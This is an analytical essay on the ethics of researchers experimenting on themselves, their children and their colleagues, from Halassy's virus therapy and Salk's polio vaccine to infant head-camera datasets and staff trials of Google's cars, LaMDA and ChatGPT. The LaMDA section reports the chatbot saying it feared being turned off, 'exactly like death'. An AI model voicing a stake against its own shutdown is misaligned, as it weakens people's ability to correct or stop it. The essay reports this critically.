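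The second premise is the strongest. Buck compares being one's own research subject with marrying oneself, or signing a contract as both parties. Pugh and colleagues agree that worries about control and deception mostly disappear when the researcher is also the subject. But consent still requires understanding, and a person can misunderstand a risk that nobody has hidden from him. Pugh and colleagues worry about this with amateurs who learn from the internet. They are less persuaded that desperation or hopes of scientific glory stop experts from choosing freely, since people with bad options or a lot to gain can still make up their own minds.

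The third premise is often false in practice. The viruses that Beata Halassy injected into her tumour were live and could in principle have spread to people close to her, though she chose strains with good safety records. Barry Marshall didn't tell his wife before he drank *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can spread within a household. Self-experimenters also tend to need help, and the people who draw their blood or perform their endoscopies have to decide whether to take part.

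Buck also argues that his experiment was health care. US rules don't require a board to review a patient's ordinary treatment, and he says he drank the beer for his own well-being. This argument seems weaker, because the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule, describes medical practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual". Buck's stated purposes include finding out how the yeast affects his immune system, and he expected that the results might be publishable, so the experiment is hard to describe as "solely" for his well-being. His argument that the Common Rule never clearly makes an investigator his own human subject is stronger.

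The argument therefore protects at most a competent person who works alone, pays for everything and puts nobody else at risk. It doesn't oblige an employer to help, and Buck accepts that a committee may refuse to spend an institution's resources on an experiment.

Annas also thinks that ethics review is needed only when other people are subjects too, but his reason is that someone who experiments only on himself isn't doing research at all. He calls such experiments "self indulgence". His main example is a man who compared two bicycles on his own ride to work and wrote up the result for a medical journal. Annas says this wasn't research because the man wasn't testing a hypothesis in search of generalizable knowledge.

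That works for the bicycles but not for Marshall. He was the only subject when he drank his culture, but he was testing a hypothesis about human stomachs in general. This was research by Annas's own definition, so the number of subjects can't determine whether a self-experiment is research. Pugh and colleagues look instead at the purpose of the activity, the intervention and the data collected. On their approach, some solo self-experiments are research and should get the usual review. Many others are treatment or attempts at self-improvement, which can be governed by other rules or left to the person's own judgement.

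### Should researchers be the first to volunteer?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought researchers had something close to a duty to experiment on themselves. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), he started from the worry that an experiment turns a person into a sample that serves someone else's purpose. He argued that the subject's own commitment to the purpose of the research can remove this worry, but consent alone can't, because people may agree out of need, ignorance or dependence. Researchers have the strongest commitment, the best understanding and the most freedom to decide, so he thought they should volunteer first. Others should follow in order of how well they meet these conditions, with the poorest, least informed and least free coming last. He accepted that there were too few researchers to fill large studies.

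Much of Jonas's ranking is attractive. Medical researchers had often chosen subjects in the opposite order, using prisoners, poor patients and people in institutions because they were easy to reach, and the ranking gives a clear reason why that was wrong.

The premise that researchers are especially free may hold for the head of a laboratory, but a doctoral student who needs a reference from that person is less free. John Davis argues in *Self-Experimentation* (2003) that because teams now do most scientific research, junior members who serve as subjects may be under undue influence. Jonas's own ranking would place such a student well below an outsider who cares about the disease and owes the investigator nothing.

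Davis also argues that a researcher's self-experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it is acceptable to enrol members of the public. It isn't necessary because ethics review and informed consent are better ways to decide. For example, a male researcher can't test a drug for use in pregnancy on himself, and nobody thinks this rules out a trial. It isn't sufficient because the investigator may be unusually willing to take risks, or medically atypical, as Maurice Brodie may have been when he took his own polio vaccine. Davis adds that most self-experiments lack proper controls and have too few subjects to produce meaningful results. He would discourage the practice except in certain cases of unusual risk.

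At the Harvard panel, Lawrence Altman, the historian of self-experimentation, defended the older view, arguing that a researcher who goes first is following the golden rule. Susan Reverby, a historian who has written about the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, called this the "fool's gold rule" because it assumes that researcher and volunteer are in the same position, when their motives, understanding of the risk and willingness to take it may all differ. She also saw some bravado in self-experimentation. The US Public Health Service had put up a wall to honour researchers who had died in its experiments.

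Davis and Reverby argue persuasively that going first does not earn a researcher the right to enrol others. Self-experimentation still guards against carelessness and cynicism, though not against honest mistakes. A researcher who is about to swallow her own drug has a strong reason to check the dose again, and if she refuses to take it, volunteers would want to know why.

Robert Banzett, who had done breathing experiments on himself with a board's approval, told the Harvard panel that one benefit of self-experimentation is that researchers can learn what taking part in a study feels like. Elizabeth Hohmann, who directed research review for a Boston hospital group, replied that investigators who want a subject's perspective can enrol in someone else's study.

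### The dispute over publishing

Journals have had to decide whether to publish self-experiments that no ethics board had reviewed. When editors at a forum of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) discussed a man who had deprived himself of a nutrient, they concluded that he had a right to do the experiment but no right to have it published. None of the journals present had a policy on self-experimentation. Another journal later published both of his papers, and nobody seems to have objected.

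Under the Declaration of Helsinki, journals should reject reports of research that breaches it, a rule that COPE has endorsed, according to Retraction Watch's *The CDC hepatitis B study is unethical and must never be published* (2026). The nutrient researcher replied that the declaration can't forbid self-experimentation because it never mentions it. He also said that requiring board approval would shut out independent scientists, who have no board to ask. But one commenter on the case pointed out that some countries, including the Netherlands, let people submit such proposals to an ethics committee.

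Halassy had a university post and colleagues to help her, but no ethics review. Her institution's board stated that her case report didn't need one because it described self-experimentation. The journals that objected to her experiment disagreed.

Pugh and colleagues think the report deserved publication, but they reject the board's reasoning. In their view it is a mistake to treat self-experiments as beyond ethical assessment, and equally a mistake to refuse them all. They separate two questions, whether it is ethical to do an experiment on oneself and whether it is ethical to publish it as science. A lack of prior approval doesn't settle the second question. Editors should ask whether the experiment met the standards that a board would have applied, including whether the risk was reasonable. Four considerations bear on that:

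- how large the known risks were, on the evidence available beforehand;
- whether anything could have made them smaller;
- whether more research could have measured them better without costing the person the chance to benefit;
- whether the likely benefits, to the person's health and to knowledge, were worth it.

They find that Halassy does well on all four. She picked viruses with a record of safe use in people, her oncologists watched her closely, a delay might have let the cancer progress, and she had few other options. Their one reservation is that she used research-grade viruses instead of purer clinical-grade ones, and the report doesn't explain why.

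The point about her options is weaker than it looks. Halassy expected the new tumour to be triple-negative, like her earlier ones, and therefore hard to treat. Forčić and colleagues write that she started as soon as the baseline tests, including a biopsy, were done, and that analysis "subsequently" showed the tumour to be HER2-positive, which drugs can target. She appears to have begun before she knew what kind of cancer she had. An outside reviewer might well have asked her to wait for the result. Her choice may still have been reasonable, but someone who already had a plan and the viruses to carry it out could overlook such a detail.

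Critics also feared that other patients would copy her, despite the report's warning. Halassy has since received many emails from women around the world who want her guidance on treatment, according to Worldcrunch's *I Cured My Own Breast Cancer*. Her story has therefore reached patients who might copy her, though the emails aren't evidence that any have. Pugh and colleagues respond that readers can draw too much from any very small study, which is true, but few small studies get this much press.

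Silvia Bencivelli (2026), in *Self-Experiment Rebooted. Historical and Ethical notes*, argues that reporters were wrong to place Halassy beside the heroes of medical self-experimentation, because her case is closer to that of patients who treat themselves outside the rules. This difference affects the ethics because Halassy stood to gain a treatment for a life-threatening disease. She could therefore justify a larger risk than Marshall, who was healthy and stood to gain only an answer to a research question.

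Some self-experimenters defend publication by saying that the experiment would have happened anyway. A 27-year-old man on a very low-carbohydrate diet ate Oreo cookies for 16 days and compared their effect on his LDL ("bad") cholesterol with that of a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug. According to *Oreo Cookie Treatment Lowers LDL Cholesterol More Than High-Intensity Statin therapy*, he would have done it whether or not a journal took the paper, and publication made the data available. This defense seems reasonable for eating cookies but is less convincing for dangerous experiments, because each published success may encourage someone else to try for one. Pugh and colleagues advise seeking a review board's approval beforehand whenever publication is foreseeable, provided the review is quick enough that the person doesn't miss a treatment.

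### RaDVaC's home-made COVID vaccine

In 2020, scientists with links to Harvard and MIT formed the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC). They designed a nasal COVID-19 vaccine, took it themselves, and published the designs and instructions for free. This went well beyond one person risking her own health, because several people took the vaccine and anyone could follow the instructions.

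The best-known legal response appeared in the journal *Science* that September. Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues (2020) wrote that interest in do-it-yourself vaccines came partly from a belief that self-experiments are never subject to ethics review or FDA regulation, and they called this belief "legally and factually incorrect".

They were also concerned about public health. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor who co-wrote the article, said the possible harms were "substantial" and ranged from health complications to a false sense of security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). The false sense of security may have been the more serious harm, because people who wrongly believe they are immune may take fewer precautions and infect others who never agreed to any experiment.

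*The Bioethics of DIY Vaccine Projects*, a reply on RaDVaC's own site, called the legal article reasonable but disagreed with most of its conclusions. *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research* (2020), a letter to *Science*, disputed the claim that the project would make people lose trust in all vaccines. That claim was a prediction about public opinion, and it is hard to test because different groups expect different things of science. The appeal to transparency has some merit, because open protocols let outside experts find faults in a vaccine's design, but showing whether the vaccine protects anyone takes a trial with a comparison group.

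Institutions could put pressure on RaDVaC without going to court. Preston Estep, one of its leaders, took leave from a Harvard-affiliated genetics project, partly because of the outrage. Just One Giant Lab, an online platform for open science, refused to host RaDVaC. The platform's guidelines banned testing on people without the relevant approvals. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* reports that two people involved said having such norms made it possible to say no, although the platform never formally reviewed the project. A third person involved didn't mention the guidelines as a reason.

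### Reviewers, recruiters and monitors

Medicine has responded in practice by taking some decisions away from the investigator. The first is whether the study should go ahead. Under the Common Rule, an ethics board must include at least one member from outside the institution, and members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. An investigator can still volunteer for her own study if the board agrees, but the board decides whether the risk is acceptable.

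Recruitment is harder to police because the pressure on a junior colleague may leave no evidence. Sarah Putney, who ran the ethics office at Harvard's School of Public Health, told the panel there that "coercion is easier to spot than undue influence". She was thinking of laboratories where nobody gives an order but everyone seems to be joining in. The 1996 text of the international guideline on Good Clinical Practice, which drug companies follow in their trials, counted people as potentially vulnerable if fear of retaliation from senior members of a hierarchy could affect their decision to volunteer. Its examples included medical students, junior laboratory staff and employees of the pharmaceutical industry.

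A total ban on recruiting colleagues would also exclude those who want to take part. Two Harvard researchers in the audience said that protecting laboratory members from pressure shouldn't mean ignoring these willing colleagues. The Declaration of Helsinki offers a middle course. When potential participants depend on the investigator, a qualified person who is completely independent of that relationship should ask for their consent. This makes it easier to refuse, but it works less well in a small laboratory where the boss can see who joined.

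Self-experimenters also have to decide when to stop. The man who starved himself of a nutrient had a psychiatrist monitor him, but they agreed that the psychiatrist would step in only if the man's life was in immediate danger, so he could have suffered lasting injury before then. Halassy's arrangement was better because her oncologists were to step in if she got worse at all.

In formal trials, people with no part in running the study do this job. *Accelerating clinical development of a live attenuated vaccine against Salmonella Paratyphi A* describes the plan for a British trial of an oral vaccine against paratyphoid fever. An independent committee of infectious disease doctors, scientists and a statistician oversees safety throughout. A first group of six people takes the vaccine, and their symptoms, laboratory results and vital signs are then reviewed. Neither the participants nor the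 people assessing them know who received the real vaccine, so their hopes are less likely to bias the results. If all six stayed well, the formula used earlier would rule out only rates of harm above about 39%. Starting with a small group limits how many people a serious and common harm could affect before somebody notices.

Safeguards such as ethics review work only as well as the people who run them. Annas describes a group of doctors who studied themselves at work and sought approval because the study might put their kidneys at risk. The ethics board insisted on a committee to monitor the data, which Annas thought overcautious. But it never required the doctors to record how much they drank, even though the study ended by recommending that doctors drink more water on shift.

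## Researchers who studied their own children

The argument that a self-experimenter has nobody else to protect fails when the subject is the researcher's own child. The parent chooses a risk that the child bears, often before the child is old enough to understand what is going on.

A child in a medical study normally has two adults who can object on his behalf. One is a parent. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) treats parental permission as a protection for vulnerable people, and the child's own assent as a sign of respect for his developing autonomy. Adults who volunteer for a trial exercise their own autonomy, while parents who decide for a child have "an obligation of responsibility", according to *How do parents experience being asked to enter a child in a randomised controlled trial?*

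*Developing a new justification for assent* argues that researchers owe the child a duty separate from the one they owe the parents, and that this duty is clearest when researchers and parents disagree about giving the child a say. If the parent is also the researcher, that disagreement can't happen, and the one adult filling both roles wants the study to succeed. Reynolds (2009), in *Parents might know what's best for their children, but do scientists?*, quotes Robert Nelson, who directed a research integrity centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Nelson said that a parent's role is to protect the child, and that becoming the investigator creates an immediate potential conflict of interest and can distort the relationship in unpredictable ways.

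### Salk's polio vaccine

In 1953, Jonas Salk brought his experimental polio vaccine home, boiled the needles and syringes on the stove, and vaccinated his three sons, Peter (nine), Darrell (six) and Jonathan (almost three). In *When the Fear of Polio Gripped the World*, Peter recalls that he hated injections but didn't feel this one. He had a second dose in front of a photographer and managed to smile.

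Before the boys got the vaccine, their father's team had finished animal studies and begun small trials with children who had already had polio. Larger trials in Pittsburgh schools came next. The boys also had something to gain, since polio killed about 3,000 American children in 1952 and paralysed more than 21,000. One summer their parents had refused to take them to an amusement park for fear of infection.

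Salk seems to have had no doubts. Jonathan later said that there was "no risk in his eyes", and Salk told *Life* magazine in 1954 that the vaccine "can't be safer than safe". Last Word on Nothing's *Polio and a father's certainty* (2014) includes both remarks. Salk's colleague Julius Youngner, who also vaccinated his own children, thought it wrong to ask others to take a vaccine he wouldn't give his family. This is a reasonable point about fairness, but other parents could learn little about the vaccine from it.

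The vaccine contained killed virus, and one of its three strains, Mahoney, was especially dangerous if any of it survived. When researchers injected live polioviruses into monkeys' muscles, Mahoney was 10,000 times more likely than any other strain to reach the brain and spinal cord, according to Quillette's *It works it works it works* (2021). Some of Salk's rivals objected to his choice of strain. His laboratory checked its batches for live virus, which gave him good grounds to trust them. His sons' good health added almost nothing to that evidence because, by the formula used earlier, observing three unharmed children rules out only rates of harm above 63%.

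A field trial with 1.8 million children found Salk's polio vaccine safe and effective, and the government approved it in 1955. Within about three weeks, five companies had distributed nearly five million doses. Some doses contained live virus because manufacturers had trouble making sure they had killed it all, and some of the children who received them became paralysed. Salk's sons had received vaccine from their father's laboratory, so their experience could not have revealed a fault in the companies' manufacturing.

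### Scans, cameras and microphones

Most researchers who study their own children do something much milder. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget based his theories of child development partly on systematic observations of his own children. He watched them play and set them small puzzles, such as finding a toy he had hidden under a cloth. This was hardly dangerous, but one parent can't write everything down, so he has to choose what to note, and his theory will influence the choice.

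Pam Belluck's *Honey, I'm experimenting on the kids* describes several later researchers, who had more equipment. Arthur Toga, a neurology professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, scanned the brains of all three of his children with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for a study of how brains change. At 18, his daughter Rebecca remembered a noisy, "kind of claustrophobic" machine, with a cage-like device over her head and blankets wrapped tightly around her. She was nervous and kept talking during the first scan, but by age eight or nine she was so used to it that she would fall asleep.

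Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surprised his wife by announcing at a birthing class that he was looking forward to experimenting on their son. He later strapped a camera to the baby's head to record what he looked at.

Deb Roy, also at MIT, went furthest, fitting his home with 11 ceiling cameras and 14 microphones before his first child was born. He hoped to find out how children learn language and use the answer to teach robots to talk. Belluck reports that he recorded 70% of his son's waking hours for three years. Roy's *New Horizons in the Study of Child Language Acquisition* (2009) gives a figure of 70–80%, but only for ages 9 to 24 months, when the system ran for an average of 9.6 hours a day. The recordings total 230,000 hours, more than the roughly 26,000 hours in three years, because the total counts each camera and microphone separately.

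Roy began using recordings of children because he distrusted his own test of a robot. He had taught it a few words for colours and shapes, but as its designer he knew how to talk to it so that it would learn. Anyone he coached would have had the same advantage, so he tested the robot on recordings of six mothers playing with their babies. For his next project he nevertheless studied his own son, whom he calls "the child" in the paper to reflect an objective stance. The label adds little objectivity, but the recordings do help, because other researchers with different theories can reanalyse them.

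Every room had switches to turn off the recording, and an "oops button" deleted anything the parents didn't want to keep. Overnight guests signed consent forms. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* reports that transcribers received the audio in random snippets so that they couldn't easily piece together events in the house. Roy's wife, Rupal Patel, a professor of speech-language pathology, agreed to the project. Roy chose his own family because he was uncomfortable observing other people around the clock. That was considerate towards other people, but his son was the only one in the household who could neither agree nor refuse.

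### Baby videos that train AI models

Psychologists have shared head-camera recordings of infants with other laboratories, and AI researchers train models on these recordings. The children supply data but don't test the models, so the main risk is to their privacy.

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of three children who wore a camera on a headband for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old and ending at two to two and a half years. All three mothers were psychologists. Ethics boards at Stanford University and Skidmore College approved the research, and everyone whose face appears gave at least verbal assent. When a child persistently refused to wear the camera, the adults put it down nearby and went on filming, though the child may well have objected only to the headband.

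The paper also gives a boy's first name, home city and autism diagnosis, which he received at three. This information helps other researchers interpret the data, and his parents may have had good reasons to share it, but he was seven at the time of writing.

In 2024, researchers trained a model on 61 hours of the same boy's recordings, about 1% of his waking hours. It learned to match words with what he had seen. Typing "sand" brings up the moment, 11 years earlier, when he visited the beach with his mother, according to The Star's *From baby talk to baby artificial intelligence* (2024). Daniel Swingley, a psychologist who sat on a research review board, told The Daily Pennsylvanian (*Subjects call researchers 'Mom'*) that a grown child might find it a little strange that strangers could connect his early behaviour with the person he had become.

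Other laboratories need permission to use the videos. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early paper that trained neural networks on them, says that researchers must have approval from their own ethics board. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), which used 138 hours of the recordings, says they are accessible to all nonprofit institutes. These checks control who gets the data without giving the children a say.

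A newer collection gives families more control. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) gathered 868 hours of video for *The BabyView dataset* from 31 families, seven of them recruited from among researchers in cognitive development. They also released 70 hours from one academic's child, who had joined before the procedures were final. Stanford approved the data collection under two protocols. The researchers discussed consent with families one-to-one, paid them for their recordings and let them withdraw any part for six months afterwards. Anyone who uses the data must agree not to identify the children or share the videos. But the recordings stop at around the age of three, so the right to withdraw them expires before a child turns four. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) already describes models trained on the collection.

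Brenden Lake, who helped build the 2024 model, recorded his daughter Luna with a camera on a hat for an hour a week, starting when she was six months old. She took part through the Stanford laboratory that helped produce both collections. Lake hopes to train a "LunaBot" on what she saw and heard. *Professor Brenden Lake Zeroes In Where Machine and Human Intelligence Meet* (Spike, 2025) reports that this was still his plan in December 2025. The recording is a small burden for a toddler, but it is harder to say how Luna will feel about the bot when she is 15.

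### The search for rules

Belluck's reporting first appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* in January 2009, and most of the 60 or so reader comments that took a side were critical. Shepherd, Read and Chen (2013), in *Children Enrolled in Parents’ Research*, then looked for rules on enrolling one's own child in a study. They checked:

- federal regulations, which have detailed provisions on research with children;
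- guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that oversees the protection of research subjects;
- the office's determination letters, which set out its findings about institutions' compliance, from 2004 to 2011;
- the websites of the ten institutions that received the most research money from the National Institutes of Health in 2009;
- the academic and professional literature.

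They found no formal guidance, and little sign that anyone had discussed the practice before the newspaper did. The practice might have been very rare or always harmless, but they thought it more likely that nobody had looked into it. Checking ten websites can't settle this, since an ethics board may follow a practice without writing it down. But some boards clearly didn't know what was happening. Gedeon Deák, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said he signed the permission slips for his three sons himself. He told review boards that he used a "sample of convenience", without mentioning that his sons were in it. Other scientists considered disclosure unnecessary because their children faced no greater risk than anyone else's.

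Shepherd and colleagues ask whether taking part could harm the relationship between parent and child, whether it compromises permission and assent, and whether a parent can stay objective and attentive to safety. They also point out that the practice is tempting because a researcher's child is easy to reach, is likely to turn up and costs nothing to recruit.

Harm to the relationship can be subtle. Karen Dobkins, a psychologist at UC San Diego, tested her twin sons with a research game. One played it well, but she couldn't use the other's data, which she said "made me worry that he had autism", according to NBC San Diego's *Eggheads Use Offspring for Guinea Pigs*. If a stranger had run the session, they would probably have discarded the data, and Dobkins might never have known.

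Unlike children, adults can consent for themselves, but the rules for those who join their own studies are patchy too. In *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies*, Owens, Anderson and colleagues (2024) would generally allow this, with an ethics board's approval and yearly reports.

### Oregon State's consent monitor

Oregon State University's *Can I enroll my children in my own research?* draws on the 2013 analysis. Suppose a psychologist there wants to enroll her eight-year-old son in her memory study. She should explain why he in particular should take part, and how she will protect him and the data. The university suggests that his other parent give permission, and that a colleague obtain consent and run the session. If she gives permission herself, someone with no role in the study should be present.

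A consent monitor then talks to the boy and asks:

- why he wants to be in the study;
- whether he feels he can say no;
- whether he feels he could stop whenever he wanted;
- whether he minds that his mother or father might see or hear what he does;
- whether the monitor may check in with him again, if the study has more than one visit.

His mother also has questions to consider, including how to keep him from feeling he has let her down if he drops out.

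This arrangement restores the second adult. A monitor might have asked Rebecca Toga whether she wanted to go on when she was nervous and talking in the scanner. The question about what parents will see is also useful, because a child may be happy to tell a stranger something he wouldn't tell his mother. But much of the arrangement is only suggested, and a boy who wants to please his mother may give the monitor the answers she wants. *Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research* found that children's relationships with their parents strongly shaped how they engaged with decisions about taking part. The questions also can't help a baby wearing a head camera, who is too young to answer them.

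### "Would I ever do something that would endanger them?"

This was Toga's reply to people who thought he should be ashamed of scanning his children. All he was doing was taking a picture, he said, and nobody loved them more than he did. Some researchers went further and argued that involving their own children proved that the risks were minimal. For that to follow, several things would have to be true:

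- The parent knows about every serious risk, including those that nobody has seen yet.
- The parent weighs the risks fairly despite wanting the result.
- The child would show distress, and the parent would notice it.
- Whatever is safe for this child is safe for other people's children.

In 1934 John Kolmer gave his polio vaccine to 25 children aged between eight months and 15 years, including his own sons, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. He then published the method as *A Successful Method for Vaccination Against Acute Anterior Poliomyelitis* (1935). He was wrong about the risks, and the vaccine gave some children polio. Kolmer was presumably as sincere as Salk, so a parent's sincerity can't help anyone tell a good vaccine from a bad one.

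Even a parent with medical training may be unable to judge the risk to a child. In 1955, seven-year-old Pamela Erlichman died of paralysis soon after a polio vaccination. Her father, a doctor, said he didn't believe the vaccine had killed her and that he would let her six-year-old brother have his second shot. At that point he had no way of knowing whether a given batch contained live virus.

It is difficult for a parent who also runs the study to weigh its risks fairly. Owens and colleagues warn that investigators may be too confident in their research and play down the risks to themselves, and a parent can make the same mistake about the risks to a child. The surgeon David Gorski, who writes the blog Respectful Insolence, makes this his main objection in *Blurring the line between scientist and parent* (2009). He also recalls a doctor who co-wrote a case report about a girl who regressed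 after vaccination, without disclosing that she was his daughter or that he was a plaintiff in litigation over vaccines and autism.

Toga said his children "were so determined to please their father that they would lie still". This can make distress hard to notice, because a child who lies still to please a parent looks much like one who is comfortable.

Gorski is less convincing on the physical danger. He warned that MRI can involve injecting a contrast agent, to which perhaps one patient in 100,000 reacts badly. Commenters replied that many brain scans need no injection, and Rebecca Toga's recollections don't mention one. Another commenter, a behavioural psychologist, saw nothing wrong with a student's approved questionnaire study of food preferences that happened to include the supervisor's child. That seems right, because whatever the supervisor thinks of the risk, the questions are harmless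 and somebody else is asking them.

Deborah Linebarger, a developmental psychologist who involved her own children in her studies, held herself to a better standard. She said she would never do anything with them that she wouldn't feel entirely comfortable doing with another person's child. Her standard still relies on her own judgement, but it would exclude some studies, such as Roy's recordings, because he chose his own family out of discomfort with observing anyone else's.

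## What staff trials of unreleased AI have found

A large company has thousands of adult employees who, unlike a baby wearing a head camera, can refuse to test a product. The company can film them, store what they type and ask them to write reports. Several staff trials at Google and OpenAI, beginning with one involving cars, are known in some detail because the company later described them or employees talked to reporters.

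### Google's self-driving commuters

In 2011, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, changed the cars' software so he could take them on forbidden routes. Isaac Taylor, an executive who had been on paternity leave, was furious when he found out. Levandowski told him the only way to understand was to take a ride together. Salon (2018), retelling a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that their Prius boxed in another car near a freeway on-ramp. The other car spun into the median, and Levandowski's passenger suffered a serious back injury. KQED adds that Levandowski emailed colleagues a video of the incident with the subject line "Prius vs. Camry" and later defended it as an invaluable source of data.

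Levandowski had altered the software, reportedly took the wheel, and later judged whether the ride had been worth it. The other driver had not agreed to take part.

Google's next trial had more safeguards. By the autumn of 2012, the software was good enough that the company wanted to try it on people outside the team, according to *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) by Waymo, the company that the project became. The volunteers, all Google employees, drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew that cameras were filming them. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that they also agreed to lose the car if they broke the rules.

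The volunteers loved the car, and all of them said it made commuting less stressful. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, recalled a Porsche owner who thought the idea was "stupid" and joined only because he liked gadgets, but didn't want to give the car back after spending some time with it.

Cameras in Google's test cars showed one man turning round to search the back seat for his laptop, so that he could charge his phone, while the car was doing 65 miles an hour. Others put on makeup, used their phones or fell asleep, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, said that Google gave up on features that relied on a driver taking over within a couple of days of a driver falling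 asleep. It decided to build only cars that needed no driver.

The accounts disagree on when the trial began and how many people took part. Waymo dated the start to 2012 and Krafcik to 2013. Jalopnik writes of "a handful" of testers, while *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) gives Urmson's figure of 140 employees, which may include people who tested the cars in other ways. The top speed in the videos that Krafcik showed was 56 miles an hour.

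None of these accounts mentions a crash during the commuter trial, so a count of injuries would have made the system look safe. A questionnaire would have done the same, because the testers were delighted. Google learned about the danger because it measured attention, which affected safety and could lapse many times before anyone got hurt. Waymo cites a study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control of a partly automated car. In another study it cites, some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, in which time a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 1,600 feet.

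The danger also grew as the technology improved. Krafcik said drivers became "too comfortable, too quickly" because the system was so good. A buggy prototype would have kept them alert, so the trial might have ended with a clean record and the product might have gone on sale.

Waymo has a commercial reason to tell this story, because its rivals sell systems that need a driver's supervision. The company also says it wanted to help people who can't drive, so the videos were not its only reason for changing course. But the decision meant giving up a possible early product, since Krafcik said Google had seen automated highway driving as a quick way to get to market.

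### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Thousands of Google employees tried LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, before the public could. One of them, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the Responsible AI group, signed up in the autumn of 2021 to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech. He held many of his conversations with it in the living room of his San Francisco apartment. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes what followed.

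When Lemoine talked to LaMDA about religion, he noticed that its replies brought up its rights and personhood, and he pressed further. It replied that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". In April 2022 he sent top executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Google leaders Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality policy, and he went public. Before he lost access to his account, he told a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it, but nobody replied.

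Google later fired him for violating employment and data security policies, ABC7 reports. In a statement to Engadget, the company called his claims that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews.

Lemoine's method could hardly have led him to decide that LaMDA was not a person. He said that he had concluded, as a priest, that it was one, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. By that reasoning, he could take a yes as proof that LaMDA was a person and blame a no on how the question was asked. Tiku followed his advice on phrasing and then had a fluent conversation. Similarly, Deb Roy had distrusted tests of his own robot because he knew how to talk to it.

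Lemoine's experience was useful evidence about LaMDA's effect on people, though he was a poor judge of whether it was sentient. He was a professional tester who knew what the program was, yet after exchanging thousands of messages with it, he was willing to risk his job for it. Google had warned in a paper that January that people might share personal thoughts with chatbots that imitate humans, even when they know the chatbots aren't human. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of AI ethics at Google, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and worried about how such an illusion would affect the public. Lemoine was one tester among thousands, and an unusual one, so his case can't show how common the reaction would be. But if one user in 10,000 reacted this way, a chatbot with a billion users would have 100,000 such cases.

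The argument about sentience also drew attention away from Lemoine's original task. Fortune (2022) reports that after Google fired him, Lemoine said LaMDA was biased against people of some races and religions, and that the builders of such systems were blind to this kind of problem.

### ChatGPT's 50 friends and family

OpenAI began building ChatGPT in early 2022, partly to improve its language models, since conversation gives a model constant feedback. Early trials mostly tested whether anyone would want to use it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that beta testers didn't take to it as the company had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk about. OpenAI set the chatbot aside and tried to build expert versions for particular professions, which also ran into trouble. Staff were no keener than the testers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told *Forbes* that "none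 of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025, a programmer's blog post for ChatGPT's third anniversary).

The team behind ChatGPT shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* reports that Nick Turley, who worked on the product, emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Liam Fedus, a researcher, recalled that about 10% of the group, or about five people, used it every day, though he couldn't remember exact figures. Two friends of the team, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

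Brockman remembered the beta test as a disappointment. Fedus said in an oral history by *MIT Technology Review*, which vaxxfacts reposted, that the test had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product. Both could be right if most testers ignored the chatbot and a few used it heavily. But both men spoke after ChatGPT had become famous, when it was easy to see early signs of success.

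Some employees wanted to wait for something more polished, or for GPT-4, a stronger model already in development. John Schulman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed for an early release. Two weeks before the launch on 30 November 2022, the team still hadn't tested ChatGPT for security vulnerabilities. It then spent much of the remaining time on "red teaming", deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

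Employees expected ChatGPT to attract a small audience. Willison (2023) quotes a report from *The Atlantic* about an office betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. These may be two contests or two accounts of the same one. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, hadn't realised that it had launched.

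The people who knew ChatGPT best expected little of it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on it, said the team spent so much time with such models that it forgot how surprising they could be to outsiders. Altman said in January 2023 that the technology looks incredible in a first demo, but after a hundred uses "you see the weaknesses". OpenAI's staff had been seeing those weaknesses for months. They also knew about GPT-4, which must have made ChatGPT seem less special.

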